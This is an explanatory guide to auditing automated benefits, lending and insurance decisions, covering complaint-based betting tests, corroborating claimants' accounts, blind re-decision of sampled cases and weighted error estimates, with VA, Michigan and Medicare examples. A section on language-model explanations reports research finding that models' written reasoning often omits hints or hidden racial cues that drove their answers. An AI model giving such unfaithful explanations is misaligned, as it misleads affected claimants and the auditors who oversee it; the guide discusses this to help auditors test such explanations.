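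For the example agency, suppose β is 1.25. Group B's share of claimants is 0.4, so βμ is 0.5. With a fixed bet of λ = 0.2, each report from group B multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and each report from group A multiplies it by 0.9. With two groups and α at 5%, the alarm sounds at £40. After 300 reports from group B and 200 from group A, the wealth would be

1.1³⁰⁰ × 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ £1,850

If the reports arrived in a steady 60:40 mix, the alarm would sound after about 245 reports. The auditors could then conclude that group B's share of reports was more than 1.25 times its share of claimants, but they would still have to divide by b to learn anything about wrong denials.

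### A test on mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage applications from 2019. They chose these records because journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in approvals after accounting for applicants' finances. They selected 183,000 people whom three large lenders had refused, and divided applicants into 115 groups by combinations of race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

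The researchers simulated reports instead of collecting them from refused applicants, using three assumptions about who would complain. In the most favourable version, applicants with healthy debt levels reported 90% of the time, and those with the worst levels 10% of the time. In another version, everyone reported. In the least favourable version, 10% of the people who had suffered the harm reported it, compared with 90% of those in the worst financial position.

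They ran the betting test on the reports in 100 random orders for each version and recorded the average number of reports it needed before its first alarm. The threshold is β.

| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.4 | β = 1.6 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy debt levels | 638 | 1,542 | 4,157 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1,073 | 2,714 | 9,977 |
| Mostly people with poor debt levels | 403 | 718 | 1,688 | 4,629 |

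In one of the 100 runs behind the largest figure, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

At a threshold of 1.2, the first group the test identified had an average true relative risk of about 1.65 to 1.70, so the test was finding groups that lenders had refused more often despite healthy debt levels. A simpler test raised alarms after only 60 to 85 reports at that threshold, but its guarantee against false alarms is only approximate. At a threshold of 1.6, with the least favourable reporting, the first group it identified had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

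The alarm came soonest when the reports were least accurate, so a fast alarm does not show that the evidence is good. Allowing for uneven reporting also takes many reports. An auditor who wants to detect a relative risk of 1.2, but thinks that one group's report-to-incidence ratio could be 1.5 times the average, has to use a threshold of 1.8. Reaching an alarm at that threshold took between 4,629 and 16,425 reports. The example agency would need fewer, because it has two large groups instead of 115 mostly small ones, but its 500 reports could not pass the threshold because the observed figure is only 1.5.

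The simulation also shows that the assumption about reporting can fail even when everyone reports. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average because more of its refusals involved poor debt levels and so did not count as harm. An auditor therefore can't justify a limit like 1.25 just by arguing that all groups are equally willing to complain.

Real reporting could be worse than any of the three versions, because the simulated applicants' decisions to report depended only on their finances, not on language, trust or a newspaper article that one group was more likely to read. The researchers also tried the method on real reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, where the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports at a threshold of 2. That is encouraging, but the United States has an established vaccine reporting system, to which health professionals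 and manufacturers must report, and benefits claimants have nothing comparable.

### A reporting system for automated decisions

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences to an administrator. The administrator would analyse the reports together as they arrived, and certain results would trigger action. The administrator could be the company that operates the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

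Most existing databases lack at least one of these parts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. This can help the person who complained, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together. Vaccine regulators, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often. The OECD's monitor collects news events about many systems. It has an entry on the HMRC suspensions, but an auditor could not use it to compare Northern Ireland with the rest of the UK.

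Analysing people's reports together can turn a common suspicion into evidence that an organisation finds harder to dismiss. The FairFare project collected pay data from rideshare drivers, many of whom already believed they were underpaid. According to the proposal, FairFare's statistics helped drivers organise and led directly to legislation. Mozilla collected reports of YouTube recommendations that viewers regretted. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the reports.

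Dai and colleagues acknowledge serious limits to their proposal. People may not know that the reporting system exists or may find reporting too much work, and organised groups could flood it with false reports. A company that runs its own reporting system can ignore the results or keep them private. An outside body can publish them, but it can't repair the software and may run out of money, as many independent auditors have. They say that public reporting systems are not yet in mainstream use for AI, so there is little evidence about how people would use one.

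### Interviewing claimants and staff

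## Corroborating reports and deciding cases again

The auditors of the hypothetical benefits agency now have 500 reports from claimants who believe the agency wrongly denied them. Some will be right, others will have misunderstood the rules, and a few may be lying. The auditors check a sample of these reports, while qualified reviewers separately decide the 400 randomly sampled cases again.

### Checking one account

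A claimant's story usually contains several claims, and some may be true while others are not. Suppose a woman tells the auditors that she left a warehouse job in March, that she told the agency in April, and that the agency refused her in June because it thought she still worked there. The auditors write down each claim separately and decide where to look before they start.

| Claim | Where to look | What the auditors find |
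|---|---|---|
| She left the job in March | Employer's payroll | A final payslip dated 14 March |
| She told the agency in April | Agency's call records | A four-minute call on 9 April, with no note of what she said |
| The system treated her as employed in June | Inputs in the decision log | "Employed", from a payroll record dated February |
| She had no other income | Bank statements | A £60 deposit she had not mentioned |
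| The payroll record caused the refusal | A rerun of her case | Not yet known |

The auditors record the £60 even though it is too small to affect her claim, because the agency would use any awkward detail they left out to discredit the file in its reply.

A source corroborates the claimant's account only if it is independent of her. A letter from her adviser that repeats her story does not corroborate it. A call note would prove that she told the agency about the job, but not that she had left it. The agency's documents can also repeat one another. If staff copied the February payroll record into a file note and then into the refusal letter, all three documents count as one source.

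The auditors classify a report as corroborated if independent sources confirm its main factual claims, and as contradicted if reliable evidence shows that a main claim is false. They classify all other reports as unresolved. They decide which claims are the main ones beforehand, so that a wrong date does not lead them to reject an otherwise accurate report. A missing record is rarely enough to contradict a report. For example, a call log with no entry for April would count against the claimant only if the agency reliably logged its calls.

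One whistleblower's account of an AI tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is only partly corroborated. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a technology fellow who tested the tool, which was meant to cut three to five days from disability decisions. He alleged that the promised savings were not real, that the tool had slowed processing by an average of five days across 716,000 claims, and that the VA removed him in July 2021 after he raised this. The VA withdrew the tool the same month because it probably did not reduce waiting times, which supports his first claim. The five-day figure still rests on his own analysis, and the reason for his removal is unresolved. A federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case in September 2026, but it decided only that his allegations were detailed enough to proceed.

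At the example agency, the auditors check 100 of the 500 reports, drawn at random. They corroborate 55, contradict 25 and cannot resolve 20. If the corroborated reports are all true and the contradicted ones all false, between 55% and 75% of the sample are true. For all 500 reports, sampling error widens the range to roughly 46% to 83%. The unresolved reports may differ from the rest, because reports are often hardest to confirm where the agency kept poor records, and poor records also cause wrong denials. Dropping them would give an unreliable estimate of 69% (55 of 80).

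These percentages are not error rates for the agency's denials, because the people who reported are not a random sample of those it denied.

### Hearing the deployer's explanation

The auditors should ask the agency about each apparent error before they classify the report, since the agency may know something that neither the claimant nor the file revealed. But it may also offer an excuse. The lending procedures from the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA, described earlier for choosing files, include detailed advice on telling valid explanations from excuses. Much of that advice involves asking what else the files would contain if the explanation were true.

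If a lender says that one branch is simply stricter than another, examiners ask for transactions showing that each branch applied its own standard to everyone. They also check that both branches served similar proportions of the protected group. If the lender says that an employee misunderstood a rule, it should produce cases where the misunderstanding affected other applicants too. Without such cases, examiners can still accept the explanation if the mistake was reasonable.

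Examiners can't test some explanations against comparable cases. A lender may describe opposite decisions on similar applicants as "close calls". Examiners accept this if the applicants had different strengths that two underwriters could reasonably weigh differently, but not if the applicants were identical. They are sceptical of "gut feeling" and ask what specific fact prompted it. If a lender blames a specific error, such as a miscalculation, examiners check whether it happened. If the lender can't say what the error was, it has to show from its wider conduct that discrimination is the less logical interpretation.

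If the explanation depends on something the customer did or wanted, examiners can seek permission to ask the customer, a step that is easy to neglect. For example, if a benefits agency says that a claimant withdrew her application by phone, the quickest check is to call her.

Auditors also need to establish what an explanation covers. A VA official told Congress that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", according to U.S. Medicine. The VA's inspector general found that software granted some claims for compensation by veterans' survivors with no human involved. Both statements can be true, because survivors' compensation is a different benefit, but someone who heard only the first could easily think that a person decides every VA claim.

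An employee's approval also does not prove that they examined the case. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) followed a hotline allegation that a representative in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day. The investigators concluded that weak oversight had let the representative inaccurately authorise thousands of decisions. An auditor can look for rushed approvals in a decision log by counting how many each employee makes per hour.

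### Establishing what caused the outcome

The woman who left the warehouse has shown that the agency held a false record about her, but not yet that the record caused the refusal, since she might have failed another condition anyway. The most direct test is to run her case again with the record corrected.

The auditors first restore the software version, threshold and inputs from the day of the decision and check that the system refuses the claim again. If it doesn't, the log is missing something, and they have to find it before going further. Then they change only the disputed input and recalculate any totals that depend on it. If the system now approves the claim, the false record caused the refusal.

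When a case contains two errors, correcting only one can leave the decision unchanged. Suppose the monthly income limit is £800 and the system credited a man with £1,650, made up of £650 of real income, a £500 burial contribution and £500 from a job he had left. Correcting either error alone brings the total to £1,150, and the system still refuses him. An auditor who corrected one input at a time would conclude that neither error mattered, but correcting both brings the total to £650, and he qualifies.

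If an officer made the final decision, a rerun gives only the recommendation that the officer would have seen, so the auditors also have to look at how officers treated similar claimants with that recommendation. A rerun also repeats any coding faults, as it would have in Arkansas.

Sometimes nobody can run the old version, so the auditors have to reason from traces that the decision left behind. Political scientists call this process tracing, and one of them, Stephen Van Evera, named two of its tests. A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if the explanation is right. Not finding it nearly rules the explanation out, while finding it shows only that the explanation is still possible. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong. Finding it strongly confirms the explanation, but not finding it means little.

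The difference between the tests is easiest to see in likelihood ratios. To update the odds that an explanation is right, the auditors multiply them by

chance of the evidence if the explanation is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong

Suppose the auditors think it equally likely that the payroll record or something else caused the woman's refusal. They estimate the following chances.

| Evidence | Chance if the record caused the refusal | Chance if it did not | Multiply odds by, if found | Multiply odds by, if absent |
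|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the record reached the system before the refusal | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun: an officer's note from that day cites the record | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |

If the record arrived too late, the probability that it caused the refusal falls from 50% to 9%. If it arrived in time, the probability rises only to 66%. Finding the note as well raises the probability to 98%, while failing to find it lowers the probability to 57%.

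The auditors shouldn't report "98%" as a measurement, because they guessed the inputs. The calculation can still show them which document is worth a day's search. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the system wrote the officer's note automatically whenever it held a payroll record, the note would add almost nothing to the evidence from the record.

### When a language model wrote the reason

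A refusal may come with a fluent explanation written by a language model, in the letter or in the file. An auditor should test that explanation like any other claim about the decision, because research has found that models often leave out what influenced them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

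In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found something similar when they had models screen job candidates, a task much closer to an audit. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by race and sex by as much as 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer race from cues such as the candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

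Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may describe their reasons better or worse, so auditors need to test the model that the deployer used. They can change only one fact in the file and see whether the decision changes. They should run each version many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the model refuses a claim in 45 of 50 runs when the bank statement includes a burial deposit, but in only 5 of 50 when it doesn't, then the deposit drove the refusals, even if the model always gives an incomplete work history as its written reason.

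This also affects the smoking-gun test. An officer's note is good evidence partly because an officer would rarely write it for no reason. A language model asked for a reason will nearly always give a plausible one, so finding one hardly changes the odds that it explains the decision.

### Why rising errors do not identify the cause

Even after tracing several wrong decisions to a tool, auditors can't assume that the tool explains a trend. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported in November that VA employees said a tool designed to speed up claims reviews makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. People who use the tool are well placed to notice its mistakes, but it is harder to establish whether the tool is responsible for a rise in errors, because much else changed at the VA in the same period.

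NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026) describes several of those changes. The VA brought back mandatory overtime and raised the case quota for lawyers at its appeals board. Its benefits arm lost 2,400 claims processors. In a survey commissioned by the lawyers' union, about 97% of the lawyers said the quotas had made errors in board decisions more likely. The union has an interest in that result, but quotas could plausibly raise errors without any software. They could also make the software's errors more harmful, because hurried staff have less time to catch them. One lawyer for veterans told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to click approve on a claim because the AI found no problem with it.

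It isn't clear that the error rate rose. By the VA's measure, the share of claims without errors went up from about 79% in 2024 to 83%. VA officials credit automation for improved accuracy. MeriTalk put that accuracy at 94.02%, though The War Horse gives a lower figure of 84% for getting a whole claim right. Crediting automation has the same problem as blaming it, because staffing, hours and the mix of claims changed too. The VA's inspector general finds more errors than the VA does because its auditors look for any breach of law or policy, while the VA uses a shorter checklist.

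Other figures suggest that errors have increased but do not prove it. The VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, but either worse decisions or weaker claims could explain that increase. Pending requests for a second review doubled. The court for veterans' appeals found errors in 9,600 of the more than 10,000 appeals it received in a year, but those veterans had persisted through several earlier stages, so their cases are far from typical.

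An auditor has to examine the wrong decisions to find what caused them. The VA's tool gathers evidence from a veteran's records for an employee to use. Government Executive (2026) reports that when lawmakers questioned the tool, a VA official replied that staff can find anything it misses. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) likewise notes that staff must still search the evidence even when the tool provides a summary sheet. Yet that review found many of the sheets deficient, and staff who relied on them wrongly decided more than a quarter of 60 high blood pressure claims. Each error has two causes, since a better sheet or a more thorough employee would have prevented it.

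The auditor could then compare similar claims that the same offices decided in the same weeks with and without the tool. If wrong decisions rose from 10% to 16% with it and from 9% to 15% without it, the tool probably did not cause the rise.

The cause of an error is clearer when no employee takes part in the decision. The VA Office of Inspector General sampled 150 death-benefit claims, such as burial and transport costs, that software had completed between January 2023 and March 2024. It estimated that 83% contained an error and that 16% led to underpayments, worth about $1.9 million in total. Staff fatigue can't have caused those errors, although people did write the rules that the software followed.

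The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a separate system that had granted about 8,100 survivors' claims in a year. Because early tests had suggested problems with claims involving high blood pressure, the reviewers sampled 80 of those and 80 others. They estimated that at least 8,000 grants had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete list of evidence, but that as few as 2% involved a wrong payment. The evidence supported most of the grants. The review does not cover wrong denials, because the software only grants claims and passes the rest to staff.

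### Deciding the sampled cases again

Re-decision tests a decision whether or not the person complained. Qualified reviewers receive the full case file and decide the claim as if nobody had decided it before.

Reviewers who decide cases again should not know the original result. A reviewer who sees that the agency refused a claim may defer to it, and one hired to find mistakes may be too quick to disagree. Somebody outside the review team therefore removes the refusal letter, the score, the officer's conclusion and the outcome of any appeal, but leaves in all the evidence, including papers that arrived with the appeal. At the example agency this isn't enough, because reviewers would soon realize that all 400 sampled cases are denials. The auditors can mix in some approved claims and leave them out of the count. The extra files add to the cost, which a later section covers.

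Reviewers also have to apply the statute and policy, since a reviewer who follows the software's specification will repeat its mistakes. The VA's quality checks of automated survivors' claims mostly tested whether the software had extracted the data properly and followed its programmed rules. They did not cover everything the law required in the letters, so they missed most of the faults the inspector general later found.

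Reviewers must also apply the rules that were in force on the day of the decision. In March 2025, after the inspector general shared early findings, the VA dropped a requirement for long written explanations. The reviewers still applied it to decisions from 2023 and 2024, when staff and software were supposed to follow it.

Two reviewers decide each case separately, because some cases are hard and a single reviewer's habits could shift the whole result. At the example agency, they decide the 400 denials as follows.

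| | Second reviewer: wrong denial | Second reviewer: correct denial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong denial | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| First reviewer: correct denial | 12 | 292 | 304 |
| Total | 96 | 304 | 400 |

They agree on 376 cases, or 94%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since both reviewers find most denials correct. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

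κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Each reviewer calls 24% of denials wrong and 76% correct. If they did so at random, they would agree in 0.24² + 0.76² of cases, or 63.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635), or about 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

That is high, but kappa also depends on how common wrong denials are. Suppose the reviewers had agreed on only 8 wrong denials and still split over 24 cases. They would again agree on 94% of cases, but kappa would be only 0.37, because nearly all their agreement would be on the easy cases. Auditors should therefore publish the whole table. Kappa also would not reveal an error that both reviewers share. If they were trained to count burial money as income, for example, they would both repeat the agency's mistake. Auditors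 can catch this by including a few test cases that a tribunal has already settled.

A third reviewer, who does not know how the others voted, decides the 24 disputed cases and finds that 12 were wrongly denied, bringing the total to 96 wrong denials. Without the third reviewer, the total could have been anything from 84 to 108. The auditors should also read the disputed cases to see whether most of them depend on the same question, such as whether a loan from a friend counts as income. If they do, the rule is probably unclear and someone with authority needs to interpret it.

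The auditors still have to weight these 96 cases before they can estimate how many of all 20,000 denials were wrong.

### What Michigan found when it looked again

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify and penalise claimants who had supposedly lied to get benefits. In 2016, the agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the program had made without staff and reversed 93% of them, as mentioned earlier. The review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that the program had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The state had by then repaid $5.4 million.

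The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency next turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Its May 2017 press release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, reported that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. It gave these reasons.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
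| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| The hearings office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging wages could make an honest person look like a cheat. Suppose a man earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and truthfully reported no wages for the other nine. Averaged over 13 weeks, his pay comes to $400 a week, so he appears to have hidden $400 in every week he claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Some reversals therefore mean only that the agency could not prove fraud.

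The final results came in August, when Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. Both rates were lower than the earlier ones. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 75% of the remaining automated findings, so the early cases were again unrepresentative of the rest.

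Human involvement probably explains part of the gap between 85% and 44%, because investigators could phone a claimant or an employer. The automated route had no such check, and claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) alleged that the program treated failure to answer an online questionnaire as grounds for finding fraud. But cases were not referred to investigators at random, and those referred may have involved stronger evidence, so these figures don't show how many errors the investigators prevented. Their involvement also did not protect people from the wage averaging, because staff were following the same bad rule.

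According to the August release, most of the reversals involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An audit should count these cases as wrong fraud findings, but not as wrong denials as the example agency's auditors define them.

Refunds were a poor measure of the harm. In the May figures, only 13% of reversed cases led to a refund, totaling $722,093, partly because the agency had often not collected the penalty. By August, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million across the whole review.

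### Two federal designs for checking denials

Michigan re-examined decisions that were up to four years old. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, every US state checks samples of its unemployment decisions, including denials, throughout the year. States draw separate samples of denials for insufficient past earnings, for the way the person left their job, and for later problems such as not looking for work. Investigators then establish the facts afresh, contacting claimants and employers where necessary, and decide whether each denial was proper. A state that examined 150 denials of one type in a year and found 10% improper would have a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points. A sample of that size could reveal a failure as large as Michigan's, but not a small change from one year to the next.

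An advisory from the US Department of Labor set out how states should finalise their 2025 results. After 21 November 2025, states could not close or reopen any case until they had confirmed that their data was accurate. The department then planned to send each state its rates by 1 December, and states also had to run the reports themselves. This freeze makes it harder for a state to improve its figures at the last minute. The programme reports errors in denied claims separately from improper denials, which is useful because an agency can deny a claim for the wrong reason when a valid reason exists. The programme's main weakness is that states check their own work.

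The second design uses outside reviewers. The inspector general of the US health department used it in the 2022 Medicare Advantage review that produced the 13% figure cited earlier. According to Pandya, the investigators randomly selected 250 refusals to authorise treatment in advance and 250 refusals to pay for treatment already given, all from 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019. After they removed ineligible cases, 247 and 183 remained, so an auditor copying the design should draw more files than the sample-size calculation requires. Coding experts read every file, and doctors read the medical records in some of them.

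The reviewers found that 33 of the 247 refused requests for treatment authorisation had met Medicare's rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the projection from that sample as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals that week, or almost 85,000 a year if every week were alike. Treating the 247 as a simple random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 18% for the share that met the rules, so the weekly number could plausibly have been between 1,100 and 2,200.

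The insurers' trade association objected that the investigators had disputed "just 33" refusals and that insurers approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Neither point undermines the finding. A random sample of 247 refusals is large enough to support an estimate, and the high approval rate only means that the errors are a smaller share of all requests than of refusals. If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse about 0.7% of all requests, which still affects a great many patients.

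However, people made many of these decisions, so the 13% is not an error rate for AI. HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) traced the wrong refusals to several causes, including insurers' own clinical criteria that went beyond Medicare's rules, demands for unnecessary documents, and mistakes by both staff and software. Of the payment requests that insurers refused, 18% had met the rules, and most of those refusals came from human errors during manual processing.

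## Combining the log and the cases into one finding

The reviewers at the invented benefits agency have now made a fresh decision on each of the 400 sampled denials. They found 80 wrong denials among the 200 that the automatic rule had marked as doubtful, and 16 among the 200 it had not marked. The log gives the total number of denials in each stratum, so the auditors can use these 96 cases to estimate how many of the 20,000 denials were wrong.

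### The weighted estimate

| | Denials in the log | Files reviewed | Found wrong | Error rate | Denials per file | Estimated wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4,000 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20 | 1,600 |
| Unmarked | 16,000 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 80 | 1,280 |
| All | 20,000 | 400 | 96 | 14.4% | | 2,880 |

The overall rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8%, or 14.4%. The formula for a stratified sample gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 11.1% to 17.7%, or about 2,220 to 3,540 people.

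The unweighted rate of 24% (96 of 400) would overstate the total by 1,920 people, because marked denials make up half the sample but only a fifth of all denials. The ordinary margin formula would give an interval of 19.8% to 28.2% for that rate, which doesn't overlap with the correct interval.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unmarked files. They include only 16 of the 96 wrong denials but contribute 83% of the variance, because each file represents 80 people. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in research data labelled by language models. In its example, the model missed 55% of the postings it should have flagged, but a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of these misses, and the precision of the corrected result depends on them.

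The interval covers sampling error but not reviewers' mistakes, which also matter more in the unmarked stratum. The third reviewer judged 12 of the 24 disputed denials wrong. If all 12 were unmarked, reversing those verdicts would cut the estimate by 960 people.

Auditors need the same weights when they count causes. Suppose the system had wrongly counted money as income in 10 of the marked wrong denials and 10 of the unmarked ones. Those 20 files are 21% of the wrong denials in the sample, but they represent 10 × 20 + 10 × 80, or 1,000 people, 35% of the estimated total. An agency that used the raw count might fix a less common fault first. With only 20 such files, the true number of people affected could be from about 500 to 1,500.

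The auditors should not add the 55 corroborated reports to the estimate of 2,880. The claimants in those reports are already among the 20,000 people the agency denied, so the estimate covers them. The auditors can use the reports to explain how the errors happened and to identify people whose claims the agency can reopen now.

### Correcting a cheap judgment on every case

The auditors can reach the same figure by treating each mark as a prediction that the denial was wrong. The rule marked 20% of denials, so its predicted error rate is 20%. Among marked denials, the predicted rate was 100% and the reviewers found 40%, so the prediction was 60 points too high. Among unmarked denials, the predicted rate was 0% and the reviewers found 8%, so the prediction was 8 points too low. Weighted by each stratum's share of denials, the average correction is 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × 8, or −5.6 points, which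 lowers the estimate from 20% to 14.4%.

Statisticians call this the difference estimator:

estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (reviewers' result − prediction) in the reviewed sample

The second average also needs the stratum weights. Without them, the correction would be −26 points and the estimated error rate would be −6%, which is impossible.

The method became popular in machine learning after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that, for an average, the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. Work on prediction-powered inference extends the idea to other quantities, such as regression coefficients, and supplies convenient software.

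At the example agency, the difference estimator adds nothing to the weighted estimate, because every file in a stratum has the same prediction. It helps when predictions vary within a stratum and are fairly accurate. Suppose a language model read all 20,000 files and flagged 80% of the wrong denials and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 15.8% of all denials. Reviewers who checked a simple random sample of 400 files would find an average correction of about −1.4 points, and adding this to 15.8% again gives 14.4%. The margin of error would be 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the same sample without the model. Without the model, reviewers would have to check about 690 files to get the same precision.

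Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. If the auditors had used the marks in this way with a simple random sample, the margin would have been 4.2 points, worse than the 3.4 from ignoring the marks altogether. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the condition for a gain when the reviewed cases are a small share of the total:

variance of the predictions < 2 × covariance of the predictions and the true results

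For the marks, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.10. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids the problem by multiplying the predictions by the ratio of the covariance to the variance of the predictions. Here that ratio is 0.32, and the margin falls to 3.2 points. In small samples, even PPI++ can do worse than the reviewed cases alone. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which the correlation between predictions and truth must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help. This threshold is only 0.05 with 400 reviewed cases but 0.24 with 20, so the method may not improve a comparison of very small groups.

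### What the correction assumes

The reviewed cases must be a random sample of the cases the estimate describes, or a sample in which the auditors know each case's chance of being selected. If the agency chose which files to release, auditors can infer little about the other files from the average error in the released ones. Song and colleagues stress that no version of the method corrects for this selection when the missing cases differ in ways nobody recorded, and that an estimate from the reviewed cases alone would also be biased.

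The predictions also have to be independent of the reviewed cases. If auditors adjust the marking rule until it fits the 400 results and then use the same 400 to measure its error, the rule will look more accurate than it is and the confidence interval will be too narrow. Song and colleagues found this when they tried it with housing prices. Auditors can avoid the problem by splitting the reviewed cases into, say, five parts and predicting each part with a rule fitted to the other four.

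Every case also needs a prediction, which is a problem if some files are missing or unreadable. When the predictions are fixed in advance and their average over the whole population is known, the estimator is unbiased under random sampling, according to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026). The example agency can compute that average because its log lists every denial. All of these methods treat the reviewers' decisions as the truth, so they can't correct a mistake the reviewers share.

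To compare groups, the auditors have to calculate a separate correction for each one. Suppose the rule marked 20% of denials in each group as wrong, but 10% of group A's denials and 19% of group B's were actually wrong. The corrections would be −10 points for group A and −1 for group B. Subtracting the overall correction of 5.6 points from both would give 14.4% for each group and hide the 9-point gap. Mozer shows that reviewing more cases does not reduce this bias.

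*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a related method for comparing groups. Within each group, the method uses the reviewed cases to fit a model that predicts the right answer from the system's score and other recorded facts, then applies that model to the unreviewed cases. In two medical audits, one of health records and one of medical images, this cut the variance by about half compared with using only the reviewed cases. A similar gain at the example agency would reduce the 1,050 files per group needed for a precise comparison to about 525, but the right answers in benefits files may be harder to predict than those in the medical audits.

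Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has gone further and let a language model do the reviewing. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke its rules. It samples risky and widely viewed items more heavily, weights them back, and has a language model label them. The company says this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The model's mistakes then enter the estimate:

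measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The true rate is (measured rate − f) / (r − f), where r is the share of true violations that the model catches and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. For the language model in the agency example, the true rate is (15.8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 14.4%. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, about half of what it flags is harmless.

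Pinterest still needs people to check a random subsample to measure r and f. This check matters even more in a benefits audit, because a model that has learned the agency's habits could count burial money as income, as the agency did.

### Updating one causal model on both kinds of evidence

An error rate does not establish what caused the errors. *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) proposes a single model for inferring causes from statistics and case evidence together. Humphreys and Jacobs, who are political scientists, applied it to the origins of electoral systems and the causes of civil war.

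Suppose the auditors suspect that outdated payroll records cause denials. The method divides claimants into four types. The agency would deny some only if they had an outdated record, deny others either way, and approve others either way. The fourth type, claimants it would deny only if they didn't have an outdated record, is probably rare here. The auditors can't tell a claimant's type from the log, because a claimant who had an outdated record and was denied could belong to either of the first two types. They might be able to tell from the case file, if an officer's note cites the record.

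The auditors first state their beliefs about how common each type is, how likely each type is to have an outdated record, and how likely each type's file is to contain the note. They then use Bayes' rule to update all these beliefs with the log and the files.

Humphreys and Jacobs give a small example in their *Supplementary Materials* that adapts easily to auditing claims. In the adapted version, half of claimants have an outdated record. On the first hypothesis, an outdated record always causes a denial and nothing else does. On the second, it has no effect and the agency denies half of all claims. The auditors draw two claims at random. One has an outdated record and a denial, and the other has neither. The chance of that result is 1/2 on the first hypothesis and 1/8 on the second. If the auditors started with even odds, the first hypothesis is now 80% likely.

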